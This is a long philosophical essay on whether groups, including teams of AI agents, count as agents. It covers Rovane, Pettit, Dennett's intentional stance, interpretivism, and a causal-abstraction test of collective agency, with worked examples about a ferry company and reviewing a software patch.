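Many AI teams avoid discussion between equals by appointing a judge. According to the *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025), most such systems settle on an answer by majority vote, by consensus or through a judge. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* describes a version in which a new, neutral agent reads all the answers and writes a final one from the reasoning in them. The judge has a dictator's power but relies on the other agents' reasoning. It could notice that B and C refuse the patch for incompatible reasons, which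 counting votes on whether to ship would not reveal.

The last possibility is delegation by role, in which different members settle different questions. Suppose B alone decides whether the bug is reproduced, C alone decides whether the fix passes, and a third agent applies the rule. B and C both answer yes, and the team ships a patch that each of them would have refused. If they swap roles, both answer no, and the team concludes that nobody has reproduced the bug and that the fix fails, a combination that none of the three reviewers accepts. Delegation can assign each question to whoever knows most about it, and large organisations could hardly work without it.

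Under delegation, departments may reach conflicting conclusions that are never compared, as in the ferry case. A fixed pipeline has the same weakness. Delegation is enough for rational unity only if a person or routine is assigned to compare the departments' conclusions and can reopen a question.

The number of people who decide therefore matters less than how the group handles conflicts between its attitudes. A dictator, a committee or a set of departments can maintain one point of view as long as some process detects these conflicts, resolves them using the evidence, and applies the result to later decisions. Even voting on the conditions first does only part of this. It keeps the answers about one patch consistent, but if the reviewers learned last week that the test suite is unreliable, the rule doesn't make them consider that today.

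### Authority, memory and carrying decisions out

A procedure on its own produces verdicts that members may ignore. If the three reviewers vote to ship but nobody treats the vote as binding, the team has only polled its members. Organisation gives the procedure authority. Members must be committed to the results, as Collins requires, so that B stops trying to block the patch after losing the vote. They also need rules for recognising corporate decisions, such as French's, so that everyone knows whose announcement counts as the team's.

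Organisation also gives a group memory, so it can use its old beliefs, desires and decisions to reason towards new ones that its members may not have foreseen. Collins, following List and Pettit, argues that control can thereby pass from the members to the group's own past states. The ferry company's board may find that a safety policy adopted ten years ago, by directors who have all since left, rules out the ship it was about to buy. The policy controls the purchase only if someone consults it and the board treats it as binding.

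Finally, members have to carry out the decision. Collins notes that a procedure that produces a decision to act usually also gives members roles that are together enough to carry it out. A humanitarian organisation with no procedures for working in a particular war can extend what it is able to do by first using its decision procedure to create the roles it needs. By contrast, three reviewers who can only send advice to another team may have a common view about the patch, but shipping it is not their act.

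A group can do all this without a written constitution. Collins insists in the *Precis of Group Duties* that collectives often lack formal voting mechanisms and command structures, and that they can last from a few minutes to several centuries. The friends at the beach can simply remember who has authority and what they have decided. Larger groups, and teams of AI agents, have to put more of this into rules and records.

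### Does Rovane read human traits into agency?

The philosopher Lewis-Martin objects that Rovane models agency on human agency and so treats mental traits, such as intentions, beliefs and commitments, as part of agency itself. Plants and bacteria pursue their own survival without any of these. Thought and agency are closely connected in humans, but Lewis-Martin considers it a fallacy to infer that thought is part of what agency is. If Rovane means the mental terms literally, Lewis-Martin argues, groups almost certainly lack the capacities they describe. If she means them as metaphors, she needs to explain what they are metaphors for.

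The first part of the objection is partly a dispute about the word "agent". Rovane is describing agents that deliberate and act for reasons, so a plant that turns towards the window is not a counterexample to her account. Pettit would presumably not count the plant or the sunflower as an agent either.

The dilemma leaves out the functionalist view, on which a group can literally have beliefs. On a similar view of commitment, a group might count as committed to rational unity if it tended to search for conflicts, treat them as faults and correct them. Rovane herself could not accept this defence, because she denies that commitments reduce to causal dispositions. Pauer-Studer similarly argues that a functional account cannot explain how a group reasons about its own beliefs and justifies its decisions. Collins replies that ordinary means-end rationality may be enough if the group also has general,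 long-term desires that carry great weight. For example, a company that wants above all to keep its promises to passengers already has a motive to check whether its plans conflict.

Lewis-Martin's stronger objection is that commitment does not show where a group ends. A political party's staff are committed to its success, but so is a supporter who only urges her friends to vote for it. Lewis-Martin would draw the boundary by identifying the processes that maintain the group. French and Collins offer another way to draw it, by who has a role in reaching and carrying out the group's decisions. The party's staff have such roles, but the supporter has none unless she is also a member.

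The tidying robot is an agent even though it never criticises itself, so Rovane's condition is too strong for agents in general. The robot's designer built its parts to work together. In a ferry company, though, the sales office and the engineers get their information from different places and act on it separately, so a conflict between them will last until something in the company finds and settles it.

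## Is it enough that treating the group as an agent predicts what it does?

To check the conditions discussed so far, one has to look at a group's records, its procedures and what it does about conflicts. Most people who deal with a company cannot do this. A hotel owner on the island knows nothing about how the ferry company plans its timetable, but she expects extra sailings in August because she assumes the company wants to make money and knows that August is busy, and she is usually right. Some philosophers think that if such predictions succeed reliably, the company needs nothing more to count as an agent.

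### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) distinguishes three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical make-up and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, we assume it will work as designed, so we can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to satisfy those desires.

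Dennett's rule is to ascribe to a system belief in all the truths that matter to its interests and that it has had a chance to learn. A false belief needs a special explanation, for example that someone lied. The hotel owner follows this rule without thinking. She assumes that the company knows about the island's August festival, since it has carried the visitors for years, but not that it knows the colour of her curtains.

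Predictions from the intentional stance are often inexact. A chess player usually has many legal moves, and the stance may only narrow these to the reasonable ones, perhaps half a dozen. But Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour we can predict "reliably and voluminously" in this way is a believer in the fullest sense, whether or not we can find the beliefs inside it.

Dennett held that belief does not depend on how clever the observer is, because the intentional stance picks out patterns that exist whether or not anyone looks for them. He was replying to Robert Nozick, who imagined Martians that could predict everything humans do from physics alone and so would have no use for the intentional stance. When a stockbroker phones in an order for 500 shares, the Martians foresee each movement of his fingers. But they would miss a real pattern if they did not see that other movements, or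 another broker, could have placed the same order with the same effect on the market.

### Real patterns

Dennett (1991) argued in *Real Patterns* that such a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than a full list, even if nobody ever finds that description. For example, we can describe a picture made of ten rows of ninety dots by listing the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits. If every row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, stating that rule takes far fewer. The rule still saves space when a few dots are the wrong colour and we have to list them as exceptions, but with enough exceptions the saving disappears.

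He extends this to beliefs and desires with an imaginary chess computer built in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. An observer could predict the computer's next move by calculating the states of trillions of cells over a few hundred thousand steps, or by working out which move would be best for White. The second method will sometimes fail, because the program may play badly, but it takes far less work.

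The same data can contain more than one real pattern. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the colour of the next dot. Jones uses a simple rule and allows for many errors, while Brown uses a complicated rule that also predicts some of the dots Jones gets wrong. Both make money, and Dennett sees no need to decide which has found the true pattern.

### From people to organisations

Deborah Tollefsen applied these ideas to groups in her dissertation, *Interpreting Organizations*. It argues that an organisation has a rational point of view from which it deliberates, and that this point of view carries authority and responsibility. On this view, we can therefore interpret the organisation, and anything we can interpret in this way is a genuine agent. *Collective intentionality and the social sciences* (Tollefsen 2002) adds that social scientists have good reason to accept explanations that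 ascribe attitudes to groups. One of its examples is that we can predict how the Ford Motor Company will respond to a rise in petrol prices without knowing what any particular manager will do.

Strohmaier calls this view interpretivism and defines it as the claim that an entity has propositional attitudes if and only if an idealised interpreter would successfully predict its behaviour from the intentional stance by ascribing those attitudes. The idealised interpreter knows everything about how the entity behaves and can process all of that information. Without this idealisation, what a company believed might depend on who was observing it.

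A functionalist would look for a state inside the ferry company that arises when the surveys are good and helps cause the company to open the new route. An interpretivist requires only that the company behave throughout as if it believed the route would be profitable. On this view, the company's behaviour determines which attitudes it has, and its inner workings are at most evidence of how it will behave.

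List and Pettit are hard to classify, because they call themselves functionalists but also write that "the performance itself should dictate" which attitudes we ascribe. Strohmaier counts them as interpretivists. That reading would explain why Pettit's exclusion of puppets and look-up tables fits awkwardly with the book he wrote with List.

### List's indispensability argument

List argues from the practice of social science that group agency is real and not just a figure of speech. His argument has two premises:

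1. Ascribing agency to certain organised collectives is indispensable if we want to make sense of what they do.
2. If ascribing a property to something is indispensable for explaining its behaviour, we have a provisional justification for assuming that it really has the property.

It follows that we have a provisional justification for assuming that these collectives really are agents.

The first premise is partly a claim about what social scientists have found to work. Besides economists' models of firms, List cites scholars of international relations, who have modelled the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War as two players in a game. The second premise comes from the wider principle that we should consult our best scientific theories to learn what exists. We think gravity and electromagnetic fields are real because physicists cannot explain certain phenomena without them.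 This justification is provisional because scientists may revise the theories or find some special reason to distrust them.

List's conclusion is weaker than Strohmaier's interpretivist principle. It gives us a reason to believe that firms are agents but does not imply that being an agent consists in being predictable, so a functionalist could accept List's whole argument.

This criterion covers firms and states, even bitterly divided ones, provided we still need to ascribe agency to the whole to explain what it does. It excludes the pedestrians on a street, since ascribing agency to them explains nothing and could even mislead us. Suppose most of them are walking towards the station, and we say that the crowd wants to reach it. If the police closed the station, we might expect an agent with that goal to look for another way in, but the pedestrians would separately find buses and taxis, or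 go home.

### Does the test admit too much?

Dennett applies the intentional stance widely, including to clams, thermostats and apple trees, and he reports that an electrician explained lightning to him as always wanting the best way to the ground. He also considers the lectern in his lecture room. If we treat the lectern as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to remain there, we correctly predict that it will stay where it is. If this predictive success made the lectern an agent, everything would be an agent.

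He answers that the stance has to give us predictive power we did not already have. We knew the lectern would stay put, and we invented its beliefs and desires to fit.

Groups raise the same difficulty. Strohmaier points out that we can roughly predict what humanity does by ascribing to it an intention to raise the global temperature. Dennett's answer helps here too, because anyone could make the same rough prediction by extending the line on a graph of past emissions. List and Pettit also require a group agent to be rational, which means that its attitudes must track the facts and fit together, and its actions must follow from them. Humanity also closes coal plants, which would be irrational if it intended to warm the planet. Tollefsen, following the philosopher Donald Davidson, requires an agent to produce language that we can interpret, and humanity as a whole makes no statements.

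The language requirement seems too strong, since it would exclude the tidying robot, which never says anything. The rationality requirements are more plausible, but they don't exclude the puppet controlled from Mars, because its behaviour is as rational as anyone's. Bruno Mölder, who defends interpretivism, replies that our everyday psychology never applied to things with empty heads. This may be true, but it excludes the puppet because of what is inside it, and interpretivism is supposed to identify agents without looking inside them.

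### Better than which alternative?

If the intentional stance must add predictive power, we have to say what we are comparing it with. For a single person, the alternative is physics or neuroscience, and nobody can use either to predict who will come to dinner. For a group, we can also take the intentional stance towards each member, which most people do well. A journalist who knows all the ferry company's directors may predict a board vote better than the hotel owner, who treats the company as one agent.

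Moen, in *Redundant Group Agency*, gives a reason to expect such cases. When a group votes on connected questions, members often have an incentive to misreport their views on the questions they care less about to get their way on those they care about more. The group may then form false beliefs, and Moen argues that treating it as an agent will not help us predict what it does.

For example, suppose the three reviewers of the patch vote on the two conditions and then apply the rule. If everyone votes honestly, the team ships the patch, which B thinks is a mistake. But B can prevent this by voting that nobody has reproduced the bug, although B knows that someone has. C honestly votes the same way, so the team concludes that nobody has reproduced the bug and refuses to ship. An observer who expected the team to believe what its evidence supported would have predicted that it would ship, but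 one who knew what B wanted could have predicted the refusal.

But once the vote is over, the team may act on its false belief, for example by closing the bug report. We could predict this from the team's recorded view, but not from B's private opinion. Misreporting therefore makes it harder to predict what a group will come to believe than what it will do afterwards.

Whether the group-level prediction is better also depends on what we want it for. The journalist's method may be better for predicting a single vote, but it takes far more information than the hotel owner's. The journalist also has to start again when the directors retire, while the hotel owner's prediction still holds. Both have found real patterns by Dennett's standard, just as Jones and Brown have. List's first premise is stricter, because it requires treating the group as an agent to be indispensable and not just useful.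 The best case for indispensability comes from questions such as why the company would have added sailings in August whoever was on the board. A model of the present directors can't answer that, and we would have to build another model for every board the company might have had.

The rival method is more powerful with AI agents, because a developer can often copy the members and rerun the whole team on the same inputs. That might predict a decision very accurately but, like the Martians' physics, it would not show which changes to the team would have left the decision the same.

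### Two committees with the same members

Strohmaier objects to interpretivism mainly by describing two groups that have different attitudes but behave identically as seen from outside. This objection doesn't depend on interpretivism finding too many agents.

A philosophy department fills its committees by drawing names from an urn, putting the names back after each draw. By chance, the teaching committee and the public engagement committee end up with the same five members. The committees are still two groups, because they have different duties and structures.

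To apply interpretivism here, we need to know what counts as a group's outward behaviour. For a person we can draw the line roughly at the skull, but groups have no such boundary. Strohmaier proposes that what a member does is outward behaviour of the group if and only if it engages with something outside the group. Sending a letter therefore counts, unlike discussing it in a meeting. So these two committees always share their outward behaviour. If the five members email their colleagues a text about teaching methods, both committees have sent it, even if only the teaching committee intended to.

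In that case a signature could show whose intention it was. But suppose the teaching committee decides to play a prank and hides alarm clocks around the department to disrupt lectures. Nothing about the clocks shows which committee was responsible. An interpretivist can still appeal to what the committees are disposed to do, because the teaching committee would admit to the prank if threatened with dismissal.

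Strohmaier then changes the case so that this answer fails too. Each committee can now dissolve itself or the other just by intending to. At a joint session, a member announces a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, each committee will intend to end its own existence, and if it lands tails, each will intend to end the other's. It lands heads, and both committees immediately cease to exist. Nobody could have learned what the committees would intend by asking them before the toss, and afterwards there is no committee left to ask. Tails would have looked the same to an outside observer, but all five members know that each committee dissolved itself rather than the other.

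A functionalist can appeal to how the members made each decision to work out which group holds which intention. Strohmaier suggests, for instance, that an intention may have to be causally connected to the agent's representation of itself. The members think of one decision as the teaching committee's and the other as the public engagement committee's, which could provide that connection. He admits that functionalists would need independent grounds for such a requirement.

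A similar case could arise with AI. Suppose the same five AI agents staff a testing project and a documentation project. Each project has its own goal, task list and decision log, but the agents use one account for both. They delete a folder from the company's server. They might have done this for the testing project, to free up space, or for the documentation project, to get rid of outdated instructions. The server's records show only the shared account, but the testing project's log records the decision to delete the folder.

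We can add the coin toss by letting a random number decide whether each project closes itself or the other. A program then stops all five agents immediately. No agent is left to question, but the developer can read in the logs the next morning that each project closed itself. This matters to her in practice because, if the testing project had closed the documentation project, she would want to know what in its goals or plans had led it to do so before she restarted it.

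### What interpretivists can answer

Strohmaier considers four replies. An interpretivist might say there was only one committee all along, but then it is hard to explain how it could have two sets of duties. Or she might deny that the committees formed any intentions, but they are ordinary, rational groups that speak intelligibly, and a theory that excluded them would leave few group agents.

A third reply is that there is no fact about which committee intended what. Dennett accepts this kind of gap when a person seems to hold contradictory beliefs or to be deceiving himself. The committees are not confused in that way, though. The coin landed heads, and everyone present agrees on what it settled. An interpretivist could insist that the members know only what they said and how the coin fell, not what the committees intended. But members can usually learn what their group has decided by following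 its procedure, and it would be odd if they lost this ability just because nobody outside could check.

The remaining reply is to let the interpreter listen to the meeting or read the logs. Strohmaier objects that this removes any interesting difference between interpretivism and functionalism. With the AI projects, it is hard to avoid letting the interpreter read the logs, because a log may be both the agents' working memory and a report to the developer, so his criterion doesn't clearly settle whether writing in it is outward behaviour. In a version of interpretivism that goes back to David Lewis, the ideal interpreter knows all the physical facts, including those inside the system. This version can give the right answer about both the committees and the projects, but outward behaviour alone no longer decides whether a group is an agent. That seems acceptable, since a theory can be right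 even if it is close to its rival.

Both committees in the coin-toss example are assumed to be agents, so the example does not show that successful prediction identifies the wrong groups as agents. The puppet example is a more serious problem for that test, because the intentional stance predicts the puppet's behaviour perfectly even though the thinking happens elsewhere. Successful prediction is therefore good evidence that a group is an agent, but anyone who can examine the group's internal workings should still do so.

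### Answering for what one says

People who deal with organisations hold them responsible as well as predicting what they do. Suppose a ferry company tells a hotel owner in spring that it will run ten sailings a week in August, and she takes bookings based on this. If it runs only six, she will complain that it broke its word and expect an explanation or some compensation. She would have no one to complain to if bad weather ruined her plans.

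Pettit thinks that in practice we recognise group agents through dealings of this kind, as parties who can answer for what they say. Three of the five elements of group agency that Pettit (2023) lists concern this ability: authorising a voice, constructing a voice and having a capacity for commitment. The ferry company's staff have to accept that certain people or documents speak for the company. Statements made for the company in May have to be consistent with those made in April, which requires resolving conflicts, as the three reviewers had to. The company also has to be able to keep its promises, so the people who schedule the ships must be told about them.

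For a long time, a spokesperson who could explain a company's decisions, admit its mistakes and give a consistent account was fairly good evidence that the company kept its commitments consistent, although a clever press officer could always bluff. A language model makes bluffing easy. Suppose someone points a camera at a busy street and sets up a model to generate statements on behalf of "the pedestrians". It could produce fluent sentences saying that they are worried about the traffic and plan to use the bridge tomorrow, and give reasons if asked. The pedestrians would know nothing about it, and the coherence would come entirely from the model.

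The ferry company's own AI spokesman might be no better connected. If it promises a refund and the accounts office never hears of the promise, the hotel owner has been dealing with a program that talks about the company rather than with the company itself. To find out more, she can check whether the spokesman's statements change when the board changes its plans, and whether the company does what the spokesman promises. Outsiders can make both checks, and a spokesman can't pass either just by being fluent.

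Even then, they would have to ask who was doing the thinking. If the pedestrians started to obey the program on their street, its announcements would accurately predict where they would walk. But the program would be making the plans, and the pedestrians would only be carrying them out, like the ship owner's crew.

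## Can the predictive test be made exact?

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) turns the predictive view of group agency into a mathematical test. A group counts as a collective agent if a simpler causal model, with one goal-directed agent in the group's place, still predicts correctly when someone intervenes on the system. A record of correct predictions may not show this. A hotel owner who assumes that the ferry company wants profit may predict its August timetable correctly for ten years without learning whether the assumption would still work after a new fuel tax or the arrival of a rival ferry.

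### Causal models and agents

A causal model lists some variables and gives a rule for how each depends on the others. In a small model of the ferry company, the fare might depend on the price of fuel, and the number of passengers might depend on the fare. An intervention changes one part of the model from outside and leaves the other rules alone. For example, if a regulator caps the fare, the fare no longer depends on the fuel price, but passengers respond to it as before. This differs from just observing a low fare, which would also suggest that fuel was cheap.

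Jørgensen and colleagues use models with two layers. One contains events, such as this week's fare. The other contains the rules that produce the events, including each agent's policy, which specifies what the agent will do in every situation it might observe. A policy can depend on the other rules. For example, if passengers become more sensitive to price, the company may adopt a new policy for setting fares.

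*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) had already used this kind of dependence to define single agents. It defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. One example is a mouse on ice, with cheese on its right 90% of the time and on its left otherwise. A quarter of the time, the mouse slips and ends up on the side it didn't choose. If it steps right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If someone starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse has time to learn this, it will start stepping left. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe will not adapt when someone widens the pipe.

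Jørgensen and colleagues make this precise with the idea of a best response. Utility is a number that measures how well an outcome satisfies a goal, and expected utility is its average, weighted by probability. A policy π is a best response if no alternative π′ would do better while all the other rules, *c*, stay the same:

E[U | π, *c*] ≥ E[U | π′, *c*] for every π′

A component is an agent with utility U if its policy is a best response whatever the other rules are.

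This definition is very easy to meet. Suppose we give a lectern a utility of 5 whatever happens. All its policies are then equally good, so standing still is a best response and the lectern is an agent. This works for anything, because a constant utility yields no predictions that could turn out false. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a non-trivial agent as one whose policy also differs between at least two settings of the other rules. The lectern stands still under every setting, so it is only a trivial agent.

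Even with the extra condition, a component that changed its policy erratically whenever anything else changed would pass the test if its utility were constant, because every policy would then be a best response. To exclude such a component, we also have to require that some policies yield higher utility than others, as they do in the cases that Jørgensen and colleagues work through.

### Replacing several agents with one

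Causal abstraction is a relation between a detailed model and a simpler model of the same system. A detailed model of the ferry company might include every director and planner, while the simpler one has only the company, its passengers and the fuel price. Two translations connect them. One converts detailed events into simple ones, for instance by adding up the sailings that each planner schedules. The other converts changes to the detailed rules into changes to the simple ones. The simpler model is a valid abstraction if we get the same answer whether we intervene first or translate first:

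translation of (the result of intervention *i* in the detailed model) = the result of (the translation of *i*) in the simpler model

This has to hold for every intervention that has a translation, and also when nobody intervenes. If, in a valid simpler model, the company is a non-trivial agent with the goal of profit, we can treat its staff as one agent with that goal.

The test uses only behaviour, so it is a form of interpretivism. It improves on the informal version by specifying which predictions must succeed, but the answer still depends on which variables the modeller includes. Kenton and colleagues point out that omitting one variable can change the role another appears to play. If the model omits the cheese, for example, the mouse seems to want to be on the right as an end in itself.

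### The actor and the critic

The main worked example is the actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, in which AI programs learn from rewards. The critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action with the highest estimate. Neither part is trying to maximise reward. The actor's utility is the critic's estimate, not the reward itself, and the critic's utility depends only on the accuracy of that estimate, so the critic does just as well by correctly predicting a low reward as a high one.

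Suppose the system controls a robot that has to choose between two doors. The left door leads to a charging room 20% of the time, and the right door 70% of the time. The robot gets a reward with probability 0.9 in the charging room and 0.1 anywhere else. An accurate critic will make these estimates:

- left: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26
- right: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

The actor goes right. If an engineer swaps the two reward probabilities, the estimates become 0.74 for the left door and 0.34 for the right, and the actor goes left. A single reward-maximizing agent would have compared the same numbers and made the same choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the choices match for any probabilities in a one-step problem with two actions and two states, so the one-agent model is a valid abstraction.

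Their proof fills a gap in an earlier discussion of AI safety. Researchers use causal diagrams to check whether a system has an incentive to influence some part of the world. According to Kenton and colleagues, Christiano questioned this method because a seemingly reasonable diagram of an actor-critic system implies that the system is not trying to influence the state of the world or the reward, when in practice it is trying to influence both. The diagram was faulty because it did not show that the actor is an agent too. Kenton and colleagues corrected it and added that a coarser diagram with one agent would also be accurate, but they did not show why.

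The one-agent model correctly predicts what happens if someone changes where the doors lead or which room brings rewards. But if an engineer forced the critic to rate the left door highly, the actor would go left whatever the rewards were. No intervention in the one-agent model corresponds to this, because the model omits the critic.

### Why a shared goal is not enough

A group can fail this test even if all its members want the same thing. Suppose the ferry company's sales office and its engineers both want the company to earn as much as possible, and each has to plan for either the old timetable or a new one. The company earns £1 million if both plan for the old timetable, £2 million if both plan for the new one, and nothing if they plan for different ones. If both are planning for the old timetable, they may stay with it, because neither can improve matters by switching alone. A single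 agent in charge of both offices would always choose the new timetable.

Jørgensen and colleagues use a game with this structure to show that two agents with the same utility can fail to form a collective agent. The detailed model has two stable outcomes and the one-agent model has only one, so the one-agent model is not a valid abstraction of the detailed one. If each office instead assumes that the other will adapt to its choice, both plan for the new timetable, and the one-agent model is valid.

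Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their method for finding agents makes the opposite mistake. It assigns all decisions that serve the same utility to one agent, so it counts a person and a robot assistant with a shared goal as a single agent.

### What if the members never change their policies?

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result that can rule out agency at the higher level. Roughly, if the members' policies never respond to changes elsewhere, the group is not a non-trivial agent. The proof needs three assumptions:

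- The simpler model is a valid abstraction, and for every setting of its rules, some intervention in the detailed model produces that setting.
- Each member whose behaviour makes up the group's behaviour has a policy that stays the same whatever the other rules are.
- The translation never merges two different inputs to the members into one input to the group.

The proof starts with any two settings of the rules outside the group. By the first assumption, we can produce both in the detailed model. By the second, the members respond to each input in the same way in both. By the third, the group must then respond to each of its inputs in the same way too. The group's policy is therefore the same under any two settings, so changing the rules outside the group never changes it.

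An example shows why the third assumption matters. Suppose a port clerk always sends the large ship if there are lorries in the queue, and otherwise sends the small one. The simpler model records only whether the queue is long. When a quarry opens on the island, more of the long queues contain lorries, so the company sends the large ship to long queues more often. Under that model, the company seems to have changed its policy, although the clerk has followed the same rule throughout.

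The theorem seems to apply directly to teams of language-model agents. Developers usually freeze a model's weights, the numbers set during training, before people use it. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a policy learned by reinforcement learning is generally not an agent once it is frozen, although the training process is. They also conclude that a thermostat is an agent only if we include its designers, who would have built it differently for a different heater. By this standard, Pettit's tidying robot would probably not be an agent without its designer either, so the standard is stricter than Pettit's.

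But we cannot tell what an agent's policy is from its frozen weights. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) describes how information in the prompt changes a model's later predictions without changing its parameters, and how an agent's actions partly determine what information it receives. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) describes the same process as a fixed map from context to output, with only the context changing. The two descriptions are compatible, but applying the theorem to them gives different results.

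Suppose a team of AI agents repairs programs every day and keeps a record of what worked. We could define each agent's policy as its response to every possible context, where the context includes the record. That policy never changes, so the second assumption holds. But the third is hard to satisfy, because our description of the team would have to preserve every difference between the contexts its members read, and a useful summary will almost always lose some. Alternatively, we could define the policy as how the agent handles today's program, given what it has read about earlier ones. Kenton and colleagues treat the mouse this way, since its policy in one trial depends on what happened in previous trials. On this definition, the policy changes when the record does, and the theorem does not apply.

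Frozen weights therefore do not rule out a team being a collective agent. The converse of the theorem is also false, because the two offices adapt to each other's plans and still fail the test.

### Five countries vote on pollution

Few real groups will fit a one-agent model exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how closely some simulated ones did. They created five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country *c* votes on its level of pollution, *q<sub>c</sub>*, and each citizen has a utility of this form:

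*a* *q<sub>c</sub>* − *b* *q<sub>c</sub>*² − *d* *Q*²

Here *Q* is the total pollution of all five countries. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution, with diminishing returns, and are harmed by *Q*. *a*, *b* and *d* vary from person to person. The interventions lower people's *a* by different amounts, as a tax or a campaign might.

The simpler model treats each country as one agent, with a utility of the same form but its own national values *A*, *B* and *D*. The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the national values, then tested it on 500 others. The errors below are the average gaps between predicted and actual pollution, summed over the five countries. The baseline always predicts that pollution will stay at its level before the intervention.

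| Voting rule | Error of the baseline | Error of the model | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 1.254 | 0.062 | −95.0% |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | −88.6% |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | +9.3% |

Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, citizens report their utilities, and payments give them a reason to be honest. The country then chooses the pollution level with the highest total utility. A sum of utilities of the form above has the same form, so the one-agent model is exactly right. The remaining error comes from the network's imperfect learning, so the 95.0% does not mean that the country is 95% of an agent.

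Median voting comes with no such guarantee, so the 88.6% result looks more informative. But the model could fit almost any voting rule with predictable results, whether or not the countries behaved like agents. Once the researchers have estimated how strongly each country reacts to world pollution, the formula can produce any five pollution levels, given suitable values of *A*/*B*, and the network computes all five values from every citizen's preferences. A stricter test would let each country's values depend only on its own citizens, and check that the country still responded correctly when the researchers set the other countries' pollution themselves.

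Under the third rule, each country picks a citizen at random and follows that person's preferences. The network cannot predict which citizens will be picked, which explains much of the large error. Each chosen citizen is an agent, and a model that also drew each country's utility at random would fit much better. The poor result shows that a country has no single fixed utility of the assumed form under this rule.

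If each country kept the same dictator permanently, the one-agent model would fit exactly, because the country's utility would be the dictator's. Passing the test therefore does not distinguish a group agent from a group that one person uses as an instrument, like the ship owner's crew.

### Integration in a guessing game

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, instead tests whether groups of AI agents jointly carry information that no member carries alone, which Riedl calls synergy. For example, if a lamp is on when exactly one of two switches is up and off otherwise, we may learn nothing about the lamp from the position of one switch, but we can work out whether it is on if we know both positions.

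The groups played a guessing game. In each round, ten agents each chose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the sum had to match a hidden target. The agents could not communicate, did not know how many others there were, and learned only whether the sum was too high or too low. If all ten make the same guess, the sum is a multiple of ten, so they have to guess differently from one another to reach a target such as 137.

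Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, in each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the game's instructions. In the second, each also received a persona with a name, a job and a personality. In the third, they had personas and were told to consider what the others might guess.

One test for synergy between pairs of agents gave a significant result in 37%, 44% and 18% of the groups in the first, second and third conditions respectively. Another test measured how much the guesses of three agents revealed about the group's next error. This was indistinguishable from zero in the first two conditions but clearly positive in the third. Even there, three agents' guesses revealed no more than those of the most informative two. Riedl thinks the agents in the third condition were mostly aligning with the same feedback rather than forming more complex patterns.

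A third test, which compared the whole group with the sum of its members, gave weaker evidence. Only about 3.5% of individual groups passed, fewer than the 5% expected by chance, although the result was highly significant when Riedl pooled all the groups. The three conditions did not differ significantly in how often groups found the target.

Riedl concludes that prompts can turn mere aggregates into "higher-order collectives". This claim is about integration, which a group can have without being an agent. The lamp and its switches have synergy but no goals, and Riedl notes that synergy also arises in simple contagion processes. Each agent had been told to help the group reach the target, so even a well-coordinated group might only be performing a joint action. To test for agency, a researcher could force three agents to guess 50 every time and see whether the others lowered their guesses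 to compensate. If a model of the group as one agent aiming at the target predicted the results of many such interventions, that would be much better evidence of a group goal than synergy is.

### Agents made of agents

Jan Kulveit argues in *Hierarchical Agency* that AI safety needs a mathematical theory that does for agents composed of other agents what game theory did for conflict and cooperation. Kulveit wants the theory to use the same type of object at every level, so one in which agents vote and produce a contract would not qualify. It should also be able to describe real situations, such as a group that gains agency at its members' expense, and its objects should represent goals and beliefs as well as actions.

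A reader's reply to Kulveit sketches a simple model of this kind. Two players each choose heads, tails or the toss of a fair coin. A choice shows intent if some combination of beliefs and goals would make it the single best option. If both players toss a coin, each may have a good reason, such as staying unpredictable in a game against the other. But no goal for the pair would make two coin tosses better than every fixed pair of choices, so their choices show intent individually but not collectively.

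*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) satisfies the first requirement by representing an agent and its subagents as probability distributions, which it combines using a rule called log-pooling. It proves that an agent can be split into any number of subagents. Because such a split always exists, finding one does not show that a system really has agents as parts.

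The causal approach of Jørgensen and colleagues also uses the same kind of object at both levels, and it can describe a group whose goal differs from its members' goals, as the actor-critic case shows. It handles beliefs less well. Kulveit wants to allow for a corporation whose beliefs differ from its employees' beliefs, but an agent that always responds optimally to the actual rules cannot have false beliefs about them. A ferry company that opened a route because of a mistaken forecast would fail this test of agency unless the modeller adopted a weaker standard of rationality.

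## Are group agents only individuals described in shorthand?

A sceptic can accept that the ferry company behaves predictably, keeps its plans consistent and even passes the causal test, but still deny that it believes or wants anything. On this view, "the company wants to open a route" is shorthand for a longer description of directors, planners and clerks, who are the only agents involved.

### Three claims called individualism

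The word "individualism" covers three claims that are easy to confuse:

- Composition: groups consist of nothing but their members, related to one another in certain ways.
- Methodological individualism: we should explain what groups do through what their members think and do.
- Eliminativism, as Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, calls it: only individuals have beliefs and desires, so no group is really an agent.

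List and Pettit accept composition but reject eliminativism. They hold that a group's attitudes supervene on its members' contributions, meaning that the attitudes cannot differ unless the contributions do. They regard their theory as compatible with methodological individualism because it involves no mysterious force acting on the members. But they also think we miss patterns in what groups do "if we keep our gaze fixed at the individual level" (quoted in Spiegel 2026, *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*).

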